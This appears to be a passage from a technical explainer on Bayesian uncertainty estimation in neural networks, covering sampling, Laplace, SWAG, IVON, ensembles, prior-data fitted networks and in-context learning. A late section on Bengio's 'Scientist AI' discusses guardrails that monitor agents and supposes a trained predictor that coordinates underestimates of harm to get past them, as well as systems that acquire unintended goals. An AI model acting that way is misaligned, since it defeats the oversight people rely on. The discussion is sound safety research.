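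w ← w + (s/2) × [∇ log p(w) + (N/n) Σᵢ ∇ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)] + √s × ξ

The sum covers a batch of n examples, N is the size of the dataset, s is the step size and ξ is Gaussian noise with variance 1. The gradient moves the weights towards probable settings, and the noise moves them away. With small enough steps and enough time, the weights spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The saved settings are then used as samples to compute the posterior predictive average.

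For the one-weight model from the section on weight distributions, whose posterior has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5, the Langevin update with step size s is w ← w − s(w − 0.5) + √s ξ. Its long-run variance is 1/(2 − s). With s = 0.1 this is 0.53, slightly too wide, and the excess disappears as s approaches 0. But smaller steps also make successive samples more alike, so the chain needs longer to cover the posterior. In a network, the weights may never leave the region where they started.

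### Fitting a Gaussian to the solution

The Laplace approximation doesn't sample during training. It finds the most probable weights w*, measures how sharply the posterior falls around them, and fits a Gaussian with the same curvature:

q(w) = Gaussian with mean w* and covariance H⁻¹, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of −log p(w | D) at w*

This approximation is more accurate with more data, as the two coins from the first section show. After three heads in four tosses, it has mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.22, whereas the exact posterior has mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.18. It also gives about 12% probability to biases above 1, which are impossible. After 300 heads in 400 tosses, the approximate and exact standard deviations agree to three decimal places.

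Large networks have so many weights that data rarely constrain them all, and the curvature at one point can describe the surrounding region poorly. The full matrix H is also far too large to store, so practical versions simplify it or cover only the last layer.

Stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian (SWAG), which Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the path of the optimiser. It continues training with a fairly high, constant learning rate and saves the weights at intervals. The average of the saved weights, w̄, becomes the mean of a Gaussian, with covariance

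½ × diagonal(average of w² − w̄²) + DDᵀ / (2(K − 1))

The columns of D are the last K deviations from the running average. The first term captures how much each weight varies, and the second adds some of the correlations between weights that mean-field methods leave out.

The width of the Gaussian that SWAG fits to the weights depends on how much the optimiser moves around. Near a minimum, with a small learning rate, the variance of the weights is roughly proportional to that rate, so doubling the rate roughly doubles SWAG's estimate of the variance, even though the data are the same. Larger batches make the Gaussian narrower because their gradients are less noisy.

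Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON) instead fits the Gaussian while it trains. It uses the same mean-field family as Bayes by Backprop, but obtains each weight's standard deviation σ from an estimate of the curvature. In a typical step, it does the following:

1. Draw weights w = m + σε, where ε is Gaussian noise, and compute the gradient g on a batch.
2. Estimate the curvature for each weight as g(w − m)/σ².
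3. Add the gradient and the curvature to running averages ḡ and h, with a correction that keeps the total curvature positive.
4. Move the mean by m ← m − α(ḡ + δm)/(h + δ), where α is the learning rate and δ is the weight decay.
5. Set σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ)).

*A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) gives this formula for σ and describes λ as the scale of the objective. λ is usually the number of training examples, so four times as much data halves σ if the curvature and δ stay the same. A fixed dropout rate does not adjust to the amount of data in this way.

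Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, report that the variational optimiser IVON consistently matched or outperformed Adam, a standard optimiser, in training GPT-2 and ResNets from scratch. It used nearly the same amount of computation and gave better predictive uncertainty. This counters the common belief that variational inference fails in large networks. However, IVON's approximation is still not faithful to the posterior, because it treats the weights as independent and describes only one region.

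### Several networks

A deep ensemble trains M networks from different random starts and averages their softmax outputs:

p(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, wₘ)

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2017, trained every member on the whole dataset. The members differ because the loss has many good solutions and each starting point leads to a different one. This lets an ensemble cover several peaks of the posterior, whereas Laplace, SWAG and IVON describe the region around one.

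The disagreement between ensemble members isn't derived from Bayes' rule. If the loss has only one minimum, every member ends there and the ensemble shows no epistemic uncertainty, however little data there is. Batch size, weight decay and learning rate also affect how much the members disagree. Bootstrapping, which trains each member on a different random resample of the data, adds variation only where the data vary. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes an agent that has never found a reward. Every resample of its experience contains only zeros, so the members tend to predict no reward in unexplored places too.

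Randomised prior functions address this. In the paper that also contained the lemma about duplicated data, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer gave each member its own fixed random network:

fₖ(x) = trainableₖ(x) + β × priorₖ(x)

The trainable part learns to compensate for the prior where there are data. The training loss does not require this elsewhere, so the members' predictions continue to differ there. The epinet uses the same idea in a single model.

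In the one-weight model, this procedure gives the exact posterior. Each member draws a prior weight p from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, adds noise ε with variance 1 to the observed value of 1, and fits a trainable weight v by minimising (1 + ε − p − v)² + v². The total weight p + v is then (p + 1 + ε)/2, with mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. Without the prior weight, the variance would be 0.25.

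| Method in the one-weight model | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Langevin sampling, step size 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Laplace or IVON, at the optimum | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SWAG with the gradient from all the data | 0.50 | 0 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ensemble with randomised priors and noisy outcomes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MC dropout, rate 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

This model favours Laplace and IVON because its posterior is Gaussian, as both methods assume. It understates the benefit of deep ensembles, which comes from finding several solutions.

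Vashishtha proposes placing the prior on the data instead of the network's weights. Each posterior sample comes from training a network on a randomly weighted mix of real and invented observations. With n real observations and a prior strength of α, the invented ones receive on average α/(α + n) of the total weight, which is 10% when α is 10 and n is 90. Their influence fades as data accumulate. An agent that explores with one sample at a time can use a single network, but estimating the spread of predictions requires a training run for every sample.

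### What each method costs

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, rate the training effort as minimal for MC dropout and high for deep ensembles, and the prediction effort as high for both. Other methods reduce either the training effort or the prediction effort.

| Method | Extra training | Prediction for a new input |
|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | Almost none | One pass per mask |
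| SNGP | Small additions to each step | One pass |
| Epinet | One small network | One pass through the large network, many through the small one |
| Last-layer Laplace | A calculation after training | One pass, with an approximate formula |
| SWAG | Some further training | One pass per weight sample |
| IVON | About the same as Adam | One pass per weight sample |
| Deep ensemble | A full run for every member | One pass per member |
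| Langevin sampling or HMC | A long chain, usually after ordinary training | One pass per saved sample |

### Comparisons that include dropout

In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues compared the main methods on data that differed increasingly from the training data, such as images with more and more blur or noise. Calibration worsened for every method as the shift increased. Temperature scaling, fitted on familiar data, did well on similar data but fell behind under shift. Deep ensembles performed best overall, and about five members gave most of the benefit. Variational inference did well on MNIST but was hard to get working on larger problems. The differences between methods were often modest, and dropout was more competitive on the complicated tasks than you would expect from curve-fitting examples.

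Later comparisons mostly favour ensembles. *VOLTA* (2026) reports that Valdenegro-Toro and Mori found in 2022 that ensembles separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty better than dropout and two other methods with random weights. Rosso and colleagues say ensembles usually give better uncertainty estimates than dropout and are more robust when the model is wrong. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard, but also rate several single-pass methods based on distance or density among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

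Sampling with dropout is therefore hard to justify in theory but often useful in practice, mainly because it requires no extra training. It isn't obvious why it works as well as it does. Networks trained on some noisy examples learn to give cautious, average answers when an input looks like noise, and random masks may disturb the hidden layers enough to trigger the same response. If so, smaller amounts of another kind of noise might work as well or better, but few studies have compared the two.

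The tests may not measure the same thing. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) compared 14 methods, including MC dropout, SWAG, last-layer Laplace, SNGP, evidential networks and deep ensembles. They used images with many human labels, which approximate the true probabilities, so they could measure each network's regret, which is its expected loss on an input minus the lowest expected loss any predictor could achieve on it. For a Bayesian model, the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty from the entropy decomposition equals the regret under log loss, averaged over the model's posterior.

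Suppose a network gives heads a probability of 0.5 for a fair coin. Its expected log loss is 0.69, but its regret is zero. If it gives heads a probability of 0.8 for a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, its expected loss is 0.24, of which 0.18 is regret. A system meant to avoid large losses should therefore decline to predict the first coin, while a system choosing where it has most to learn should pick the second.

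Paplhám and colleagues ranked the methods by how well each one's epistemic scores identified regret, then correlated this ranking with those from other common tests. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Data | Detecting unfamiliar inputs (similar / very different) | Choosing examples to label | Declining risky predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
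| DCIC image datasets (median) | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 |
| APPA-REAL (ages of faces) | 0.64 / 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.92 |

The correlations on CIFAR-10H and APPA-REAL are low because each test rewards a different quantity. Random variation between training runs doesn't explain them, since two runs of the regret test on these datasets gave rankings that correlated at 0.93 and 0.92. The ideal score for detecting unfamiliar inputs depends only on how common an input is in each of the two sources, not on the network's error. The ideal score for choosing which input to label depends on how much the label would improve predictions elsewhere. A strange image can have high regret and still be useless to label because nothing else resembles it.

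Paplhám and colleagues confirmed this by choosing examples with the true regret, which no real method could know. On the DCIC datasets, this worked about as well as random choice or worse, and simpler scores such as the entropy of the prediction generally selected better labels. Poor results in choosing examples therefore don't prove that a method's uncertainty is wrong. In the naval propulsion test in the previous section, however, a Gaussian process did well with the same selection rule, so dropout's variance was probably at fault there.

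The correlations in the last column are high because, on most of the datasets, the inputs with high total loss also have high regret, so the data can't show whether a method separates the two kinds of uncertainty. On two datasets where total loss and regret clearly differ, combining a typical method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates brought it only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal than using the better estimate alone. The benchmark is also limited because it uses one architecture per dataset, and because regret includes errors from a poorly chosen or badly trained model, which a posterior over the weights wouldn't necessarily reflect.

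### What real posteriors look like

None of these tests shows how exact Bayesian inference would perform in a realistic network. In 2021 Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on image and text classifiers, using hundreds of specialised processors. On test data similar to the training data, HMC predicted better than ordinary training and deep ensembles. The predictions of deep ensembles were about as close to HMC's as those of a standard Langevin sampler, and closer than those of mean-field variational inference. This is surprising because deep ensembles were not derived from Bayesian inference. Still, all the methods that needed less computation gave predictions that differed clearly from HMC's.

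Under some shifts, such as noise corrupting the images, HMC was less accurate than ordinary training. One reason involves pixels that are always black during training. The training data don't constrain the weights on those pixels, so their posterior is the same as their prior, whereas ordinary training with weight decay sets them to zero. If each weight has prior variance 1 and noise gives 100 such pixels a brightness of 0.5, they add a random contribution with variance 25 to a unit's input. The posterior correctly represents the uncertainty about these weights, but the resulting predictions can still be much worse.

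A closer match to the posterior doesn't always mean better predictions, because the posterior depends on the prior. An independent Gaussian prior on each weight doesn't encode the belief that a pixel that was uninformative in training will probably stay uninformative.

A related dispute concerns cold posteriors. In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues found that networks often predicted better when they raised the posterior to a power:

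p(w | D)^(1/T), with T below 1

For a Gaussian posterior, this multiplies the variance by T, so T = 0.1 reduces a variance of 0.5 to 0.05. As T approaches zero, only the most probable weights remain. If exact inference were appropriate for these models, T = 1 should perform well, so the finding suggested a fault in the prior or the likelihood.

Izmailov and colleagues found little need for cold posteriors and attributed the effect mainly to data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of each image. Applying Bayes' rule requires knowing how much evidence a cropped or mirrored copy adds, and the usual calculation doesn't settle this. Lowering T gives the data more weight. The likelihood matters too, because the carefully checked labels in standard image datasets contain less noise than a softmax model with a Gaussian prior tends to assume. Both explanations place the fault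 in the models researchers had been using, not in Bayes' rule.

### The argument for sampling

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that sampling should now replace simpler approximations as the main approach to Bayesian deep learning. They accept that much of the cold posterior effect came from augmentation and the choice of likelihood. Their main claim is that sampling has become much faster. It used to take 10 or 100 times as long as ordinary training, but recent methods first train several networks, then start a chain from each solution. The sampling phase takes about as long as the initial training.

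Their example is a small regression network with three hidden layers of 16 units. One chain of 1,000 samples predicted about as well as an ensemble of 35 networks, which took longer to train even in parallel. They also collect results from larger networks:

| Network and data | Measure | Comparison method | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 million weights, CIFAR-10 | Average log probability of the true class (higher is better) | −0.30, deep ensemble | −0.26 |
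| 22 million weights, Imagenette | Average log probability of the true class (higher is better) | −0.99, deep ensemble | −0.77 |
| 73 million weights, CIFAR-10 | Log loss (lower is better) | 0.56, averaged weights | 0.31 |

On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, the difference corresponds to about 25% more probability on a typical correct answer, with the same accuracy of 77%. On CIFAR-10, the first result corresponds to only 4% more. These results are promising, but they come from studies proposing sampling methods, and the first two rows come from a single study by Sommer's own group. The third comparison is not against an ensemble. In the first row, accuracy is 90% for the ensemble and 91% for sampling. Both are below the roughly 95% that this type of network usually reaches with data augmentation, so the gain might not hold in a better-trained network.

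Sommer and Rügamer answer several objections:

- Nobody can verify that a chain has covered the posterior of a large network. They agree, and describe sampling as an approximation too, but a more flexible one than a single Gaussian.
- Variational and Laplace methods may always scale further. They reply that better predictions can justify sampling where the costs are similar, and that optimisation can supply good starting points.
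- Independent Gaussian priors on the weights look arbitrary. They cite good recent results with such priors, though good predictions on familiar data don't answer the problem of the black pixels.
- Storing many copies of a very large model seems impossible. They suggest that organisations able to train such models could store the copies, and that others could sample only a small part of the weights.

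They concede that prediction is the main obstacle. Each saved sample needs its own pass, and by their estimate a sampled network can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one, even with ten processor cores working in parallel. They propose compressing the samples into a smaller set after training, which is still a research problem. Until that works, a system that has to answer quickly can't use most of the samples.

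### Calibrating both kinds of uncertainty

None of these methods guarantees calibration. Temperature scaling can correct an ensemble's average prediction, but it raises or lowers confidence everywhere at once. *JUCAL* proposes using two constants, one for the confidence of each member and one for their disagreement. If member m outputs logits fₘ(x) and the members' average is f̄(x), the corrected prediction is

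p(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ softmax( [(1 − c₂) f̄(x) + c₂ fₘ(x)] / c₁ )

Lowering c₁ makes every member more confident. Raising c₂ moves the members further from their average, which has a large effect where they already disagree and none where they agree. A grid search finds the pair of values with the lowest log loss on held-out data.

For example, suppose an ensemble of two networks chooses between two classes. Both networks give a logit difference of 2 on a familiar input, but they give 1 and 3 on an unfamiliar one.

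| Setting | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected (c₁ = 1, c₂ = 1) | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| c₁ = 0.8, c₂ = 3 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

One temperature couldn't raise the first probability and lower the second.

The tests of the method covered images and six text-classification datasets, each in full and with a tenth of the data. On text, the method reduced the log loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods. A corrected ensemble of five models usually did better than an ensemble of 50 with a single temperature or no correction, and needed about a tenth of the computation for prediction. For the corrected ensembles of 50, the estimated epistemic uncertainty fell on all six datasets when the training data increased tenfold, while the aleatoric part showed no consistent trend.

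Fitting the two constants takes a fairly large held-out set, and the researchers used inputs like the training data. If every ensemble member gives the same wrong answer to a strange input, no value of c₂ will make them disagree. The same formula could rescale the spread of dropout passes, but a band that is too narrow in a gap between data points and too wide near the data would keep that shape.

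## Can a network be trained to carry out Bayesian updating itself?

The methods so far approximate a separate posterior for each dataset. The alternative is to train one network on a very large number of simulated datasets, until it can take a whole new dataset as input and return the posterior predictive distribution in a single pass. The network's weights have single values rather than distributions. Its predictions reflect uncertainty about the process that generated the data, and it learns how large that uncertainty should be from the variety of the simulations.

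### Training on simulated datasets

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, call such a network a prior-data fitted network (PFN). The method needs a prior over tasks, which can be any program that generates random datasets. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a task from the prior, such as a function or the bias of a coin.
2. Use it to generate a labelled dataset D and some further examples (x, y).
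3. Give the network D and the inputs x, but hide the labels y.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the log loss on the hidden labels, −log q(y | x, D), where q is the network's prediction.

The network is a transformer, the architecture behind language models. At prediction time, a real dataset replaces D, and the network learns from the examples in its input without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning.

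To find what this loss rewards, consider all the simulations that happen to produce the same D and x. Their average loss is

−Σᵧ p(y | x, D) log q(y | x, D) = entropy of p + KL(p ‖ q)

where p(y | x, D) is the frequency of label y among them. A task appears among these simulations in proportion to its prior probability times the likelihood of D, which is its posterior probability. So p is the posterior predictive. Its entropy doesn't depend on the network, and the KL divergence is zero only when q equals p. A flexible enough network with the lowest possible loss therefore returns the posterior predictive for every dataset that the prior can generate.

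Suppose the program simulates a million coins, with every bias equally likely, and tosses each coin five times with the last toss hidden. The first four tosses are equally likely to give any number of heads from zero to four, so about 200,000 coins show three heads, and about 133,000 of those land heads on the hidden toss. For this group, the average loss is 0.637 if the network outputs 0.67 and 0.654 if it outputs the maximum-likelihood estimate of 0.75. Training therefore pushes the output towards 0.67, the mean of the posterior Beta(4, 2), although no training example contains a posterior.

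This doesn't contradict the proof by Bengs and colleagues that a loss computed from single labels can't favor a faithful second-order distribution, because a PFN outputs only the average probability.

### Neural processes and the first tests

Garnelo and colleagues introduced a forerunner of this approach, neural processes, in 2018. A conditional neural process turns each labelled example into a list of numbers, averages the lists and predicts new labels from the average. Like the network of Müller and colleagues, it learns across many datasets, but Müller and colleagues say their training data differ. They generate every dataset from an explicit prior, which defines a posterior predictive to compare the network's predictions with.

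The first tests used Gaussian processes, whose posterior predictive has an exact formula. Given two observed points, the PFN's mean and confidence band were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and clearly closer than those of an attentive neural process, a later variant of the neural process. The match remained close for datasets of up to 2,000 examples and improved with more simulated training data. For regression, the network outputs a probability for each of many intervals of the target value, so its prediction can have several peaks.

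PFNs can also imitate Bayesian neural networks if the data for each simulated task comes from a network with random weights. To reach the same accuracy on a new dataset, Bayes by Backprop needed about 1,000 times as long as the PFN, and a form of HMC needed about 10,000 times as long. These figures exclude the PFN's training time, and the simulated networks had only two layers of 5 or 64 units.

On about 20 real tables with 30 labelled rows each, a PFN trained on data simulated from neural networks had an expected calibration error of 0.025. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, had an error of 0.066, and Bayes by Backprop had 0.089. But a PFN trained on data simulated from Gaussian processes had 0.067. Much of the advantage therefore came from the choice of prior.

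### TabPFN

Prediction from tables became the main application of PFNs. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a PFN called TabPFN on about 130 million synthetic tables in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. To make each table, their program draws a random graph of causes and effects and assigns each link a function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree. It then passes random noise through the graph and takes some of the nodes as columns and one as the label. It also deletes some values so that the network learns to handle missing entries.

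On 29 real classification tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN's default version scored 0.939 for ranking cases correctly, against 0.752 for CatBoost, the best untuned competitor. Scores are scaled on each table from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best, so the gap reflects how consistently TabPFN came near the top, not how much more accurate it was. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds per table on average and beat competitors that had been tuned for four hours. CatBoost won on some tables and, once trained, predicts a single case about 1,000 times faster than TabPFN.

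Later versions handle larger tables. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) raised the limit to 50,000 rows, and *TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) reports a limit of a million rows and the best results on TabArena, a standard benchmark. Both reports come from the developers. The software from Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, now uses version 3.5 by default.

The 2025 version departs from pure Bayesian prediction in two ways. Reordering the columns can change its output, so Hollmann and colleagues average over shuffled copies of the table. They also apply a fixed temperature of 0.9 for calibration, which would turn the coin's 0.67 into 0.68. An exact posterior predictive would already be calibrated if real tables followed the prior.

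### How well calibrated are the predictions?

TabPFN is fairly well calibrated on real tables. *TabTune* (2025) found average calibration errors of about 0.03 to 0.05 for versions 2 and 2.5 on three collections of datasets. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) applied TabPFN to features that other networks had extracted from data such as images and text. TabPFN ranked best on average for calibration, although logistic regression was slightly more accurate. Temperature scaling brought the competitors' calibration error down to TabPFN's level, but their log loss remained higher.

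Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients so that he could check predictions against their true risks. He registered the analysis in advance and compared three pretrained networks with a form of logistic regression designed for small samples. The table shows how often each model, given 3,000 patients, produced risks that were close to the truth in their average level and in how extreme they were.

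| Model | 3% of patients have the event | 10% or 30% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | 35–50% of samples | 63–83% of samples |
| TabICLv2 | 1–3% of samples | 8–39% of samples |

TabPFN-3.5's average distance from the true risks was equivalent to logistic regression's in 44 of the 48 main scenarios and smaller in the other four, which all had 200 patients and rare events. Across 1,000 randomly drawn designs, the pretrained networks had clearly lower error in 25 to 38% and clearly higher error in none. Part of TabICLv2's error came from its temperature of 0.9. At 3,000 patients, raising the temperature to 1 removed up to about half of the error in the scenarios that Ebrahim tested.

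The failures in the table do not by themselves show that the networks update incorrectly. An exact posterior predictive is calibrated on average over tasks drawn from the prior, but not for each task separately, so predictions for a hospital with only one task may still be miscalibrated. For example, if a fair coin lands heads in three of four tosses, the correct predicted probability of heads under a uniform prior is 0.67, although the true probability is 0.5.

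### When the real data do not fit the prior

A PFN's answers are Bayesian only relative to the program that generated its training data. The table gives the ideal output for the next toss under three such programs.

| Coins simulated in training | After 3 heads in 4 tosses | After 300 heads in 400 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Every bias equally likely | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Nearly all close to fair, Beta(50, 50) | 0.51 | 0.70 |
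| None that favour heads (biases from 0 to 0.5) | 0.39 | 0.498 |

With the second program, the output moves towards the observed frequency as tosses accumulate, because the prior gives some probability to every bias. With the third, the output can never exceed 0.5, and more data only concentrate the ideal posterior further on a wrong value. A trained network might not even return 0.498. A run of 300 heads in 400 tosses is so improbable under the third program that it would never occur in training, so the loss would not determine the network's answer for such a run.

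The same applies to tables. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) states that such a network works on a real table to the extent that the table resembles the simulated ones. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that a mismatch can worsen accuracy and calibration, so it treats the fit to loan data as an empirical question. Mismatch can also arise after the labelled data were collected. In Ebrahim's study, no model coped with a difference in how common the event was between two real populations, but recalibrating on 500 local patients largely corrected the predictions.

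In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, someone who doubts the prior can write down another and repeat the calculation. With a PFN, changing the prior generally means retraining the network on new simulations.

### Separating ignorance from noise

The ideal PFN outputs a 0.67 probability of heads both after three heads in four tosses and after 2,000 heads in 3,000 tosses. The posterior standard deviation of the coin's bias is 0.18 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, but the output is the same because it is a single probability that combines the randomness of the toss with uncertainty about the bias.

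The two cases differ in how much further data would change the output. Martingale posterior methods use this by simulating the missing data:

1. Draw the next outcome from the current prediction.
2. Add it to the dataset as if it were real, and predict again.
3. Repeat until the prediction settles, and record its value.
4. Start again from the real data, many times over.

After three heads in four tosses, a simulated head moves the prediction to 5/7 and a simulated tail moves it to 4/7. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, is exactly 2/3, the current prediction. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value is a martingale, hence the name. For the coin, the recorded values follow Beta(4, 2), the exact posterior. One simulated toss is enough to find the variance, using the formula for pairs of labels from Johnson and colleagues: 2/3 ×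 (5/7 − 2/3) = 0.032, a standard deviation of 0.18.

A trained PFN only approximates these predictions, and its errors can build up over long simulated sequences. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025) takes estimates from a PFN and applies a separate resampling scheme, proven to converge, to produce a range for a quantity such as the mean outcome at a given input. The paper reports that these ranges are well calibrated and take seconds to compute.

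The estimated uncertainty still depends on how the missing data are simulated. If a coin lands heads four times in four, resampling gives no uncertainty, as with the agent that had never found a reward, whereas the uniform prior leaves a standard deviation of 0.14. *Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks using Data Augmentation* (2024) shows the same contrast in two dimensions. If future data resemble the existing observations, the uncertainty is small and lies mostly near the boundary between classes. If future inputs and labels could be anything, it is high wherever data are scarce. The paper concludes that no single choice is correct unless one knows the process that generates the data.

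### Is in-context learning Bayesian inference?

The argument for PFNs applies to any transformer that learns from examples in its input. A transformer that reaches the lowest possible loss on tasks drawn from a prior must give Bayesian answers on such tasks, whatever it computes internally. Experiments have to determine how close real transformers come to this.

On simple simulated tasks, trained networks come very close to exact Bayesian updating. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), the average squared difference between a transformer's predictions and the exact Bayesian ones was below 0.01 on 1,000 test prompts. *Universal priors* (2026) compared a transformer with the exact Bayesian estimator in cases with 2, 5 or 10 possible priors. The difference between the two was small relative to the estimator's own avoidable error.

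These results are partly a check that training worked, since the loss rewards the Bayesian answer on tasks like the training tasks. A harder test uses tasks that differ from those in training. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025) trained transformers to sample from the posteriors of models such as mixtures of Gaussians. According to the summary in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the samples often matched or came close to those of standard methods such as HMC, and often stayed close when the test datasets differed from the training ones.

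*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that transformers had more difficulty approximating Bayesian updating when the inputs had more dimensions or the prior was a mixture of more components. The approximation may also be worse on sequences longer than those in training. For these, the theory in *Universal priors* assumes that a transformer approximates a posterior in which the likelihood is raised to some power α. With α = 0.25, 300 heads in 400 tosses would count as 75 in 100. The predicted probability of heads would hardly change, but the posterior standard deviation would double from 0.02 to 0.04. Tests that compare only average predictions could miss this error.

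A rival account is that transformers learn in context by gradient descent. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that suitable transformers can implement gradient-based learning algorithms. The two accounts can be hard to distinguish. In the one-weight model from earlier sections, with a single observation of 1, the posterior mean is 0.5. One gradient step of size 0.5 on half the squared error, starting from zero, also gives 0.5. With four observations of 1, the posterior mean rises to 0.8, while the same step on the average error still gives 0.5. But a transformer could learn a step size that depends on the number of examples, and its predictions would then match Bayes' rule again.

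The gradient descent and Bayesian accounts can both be true, because the first describes how the network computes its outputs and the second mainly describes the outputs themselves. The evidence supports the Bayesian account for small transformers trained on simulated tasks with a known prior. Ordinary text has no explicit prior, so a language model's outputs can't be compared with an exact Bayesian answer.

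### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to extend Bayesian prediction to statements about the world in general. He worries that systems trained to imitate people and win their approval may acquire goals that nobody specified. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without acting. It would maintain a posterior over theories, favouring those that are simple and fit the data. If two theories are equally simple and fit equally well, but only one predicts that an action will cause harm, a system that uses only the other theory will predict no harm. Averaging over both gives half the probability of harm that the theory predicting harm gives.

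*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the training idea in more detail. A network called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given other statements. The training data distinguish facts, such as direct measurements, from claims somebody made. Suppose a statement has a prior probability of 30%, and an advocate would assert it with probability 90% if it were true and 60% if it were false. Hearing the assertion raises the probability only to 39%. A model that imitates the advocate would assert the statement 69% of the time.

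The Predictor can answer in one pass or use an Explainer, a second network that generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, which the Predictor evaluates and averages over. Training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning it depends only on the prior and a fixed dataset and never rewards a prediction for the effects of its use. Separate code handles any actions. A guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would increase the odds of harm too much.

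To cause serious harm despite the guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such networks are rare among those with similar training loss, and that consequence-invariant training does not favour them. Under these assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor.

The main question is how rare coordinated errors are. If harm requires 20 underestimates, each with an independent 10% chance, the probability of all 20 is 10⁻²⁰. But if one misconception with a 10% chance would cause all of them, the probability is 10%. A network uses the same weights for every question, so its errors are unlikely to be independent. The paper gives reasons to expect dangerous patterns to be rare, but how rare they are in an actual trained network would have to be measured.

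The guarantee is also relative to the Bayesian posterior, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data or the prior fail to reveal, just as a PFN trained on the wrong coins can make confident but wrong predictions. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse and honest mistakes, and they acknowledge that others could build the Predictor into an agent. *AI and World Models* (2026) treats technical feasibility as an open question and notes that any proof of safety depends on the system's model of the world. The Predictor would also be harder to test than a PFN. Müller and colleagues could compare their network with an exact Gaussian process, but nobody can compute the exact posterior for arbitrary statements in natural language.

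The 2026 paper is theoretical, and it lists requirements for separating facts from claims but doesn't give a completed algorithm. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) describes the system as still under construction. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio planned at the launch to demonstrate the method with open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to fund training at the scale of the leading systems. He considers that scale necessary because a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it monitors.

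## Do these methods work in large language models?

Training an ensemble of large language models is usually too expensive, so researchers have mostly modeled uncertainty in a small part of one model or estimated it from smaller models. Many of their tests use multiple-choice questions, which are easier to handle than free text.

### Dropout in pretraining

MC dropout assumes a network trained with dropout, and many large language models probably weren't trained with it. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) reports that BERT, GPT-2 and T5 (2019–2020) used a dropout rate of 0.1, whereas the developers of LLaMA (2023) don't mention dropout. LLaMA may still have used it, but Liu and colleagues describe a general trend of removing dropout from large-scale pretraining.

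Dropout was meant to prevent overfitting, which is mainly a problem when a network sees the same examples many times. Text is so abundant that even the largest models typically go through their data only about once, according to *No Train No Gain* (2023). *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) suggested that when data are scarce, the dropout rate should be zero during the first pass and increase in later passes.

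Liu and colleagues pretrained BERT and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, at dropout rates between 0 and 0.3. The models trained without dropout predicted held-out text better and scored higher on grammar and question answering. Higher dropout rates made the results worse, and using dropout only for the first 35% of training was also worse than not using it. Even the largest of these models is small by current standards. They still used dropout when fine-tuning BERT for question answering, because fine-tuning took several passes through a small dataset.

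### Adding dropout afterwards

Dropout can be switched on in a network trained without it, but Gal and Ghahramani's derivation no longer applies, because training never fitted the weights to work with dropout. For example, suppose a model adds two weighted inputs, both always 1, and the correct output is 1. Any two weights that sum to 1 fit perfectly. The table shows the spread of the model's outputs at a dropout rate of 0.1.

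| Weights | Output without dropout | Standard deviation with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 10 and −9 | 1 | 4.04 |

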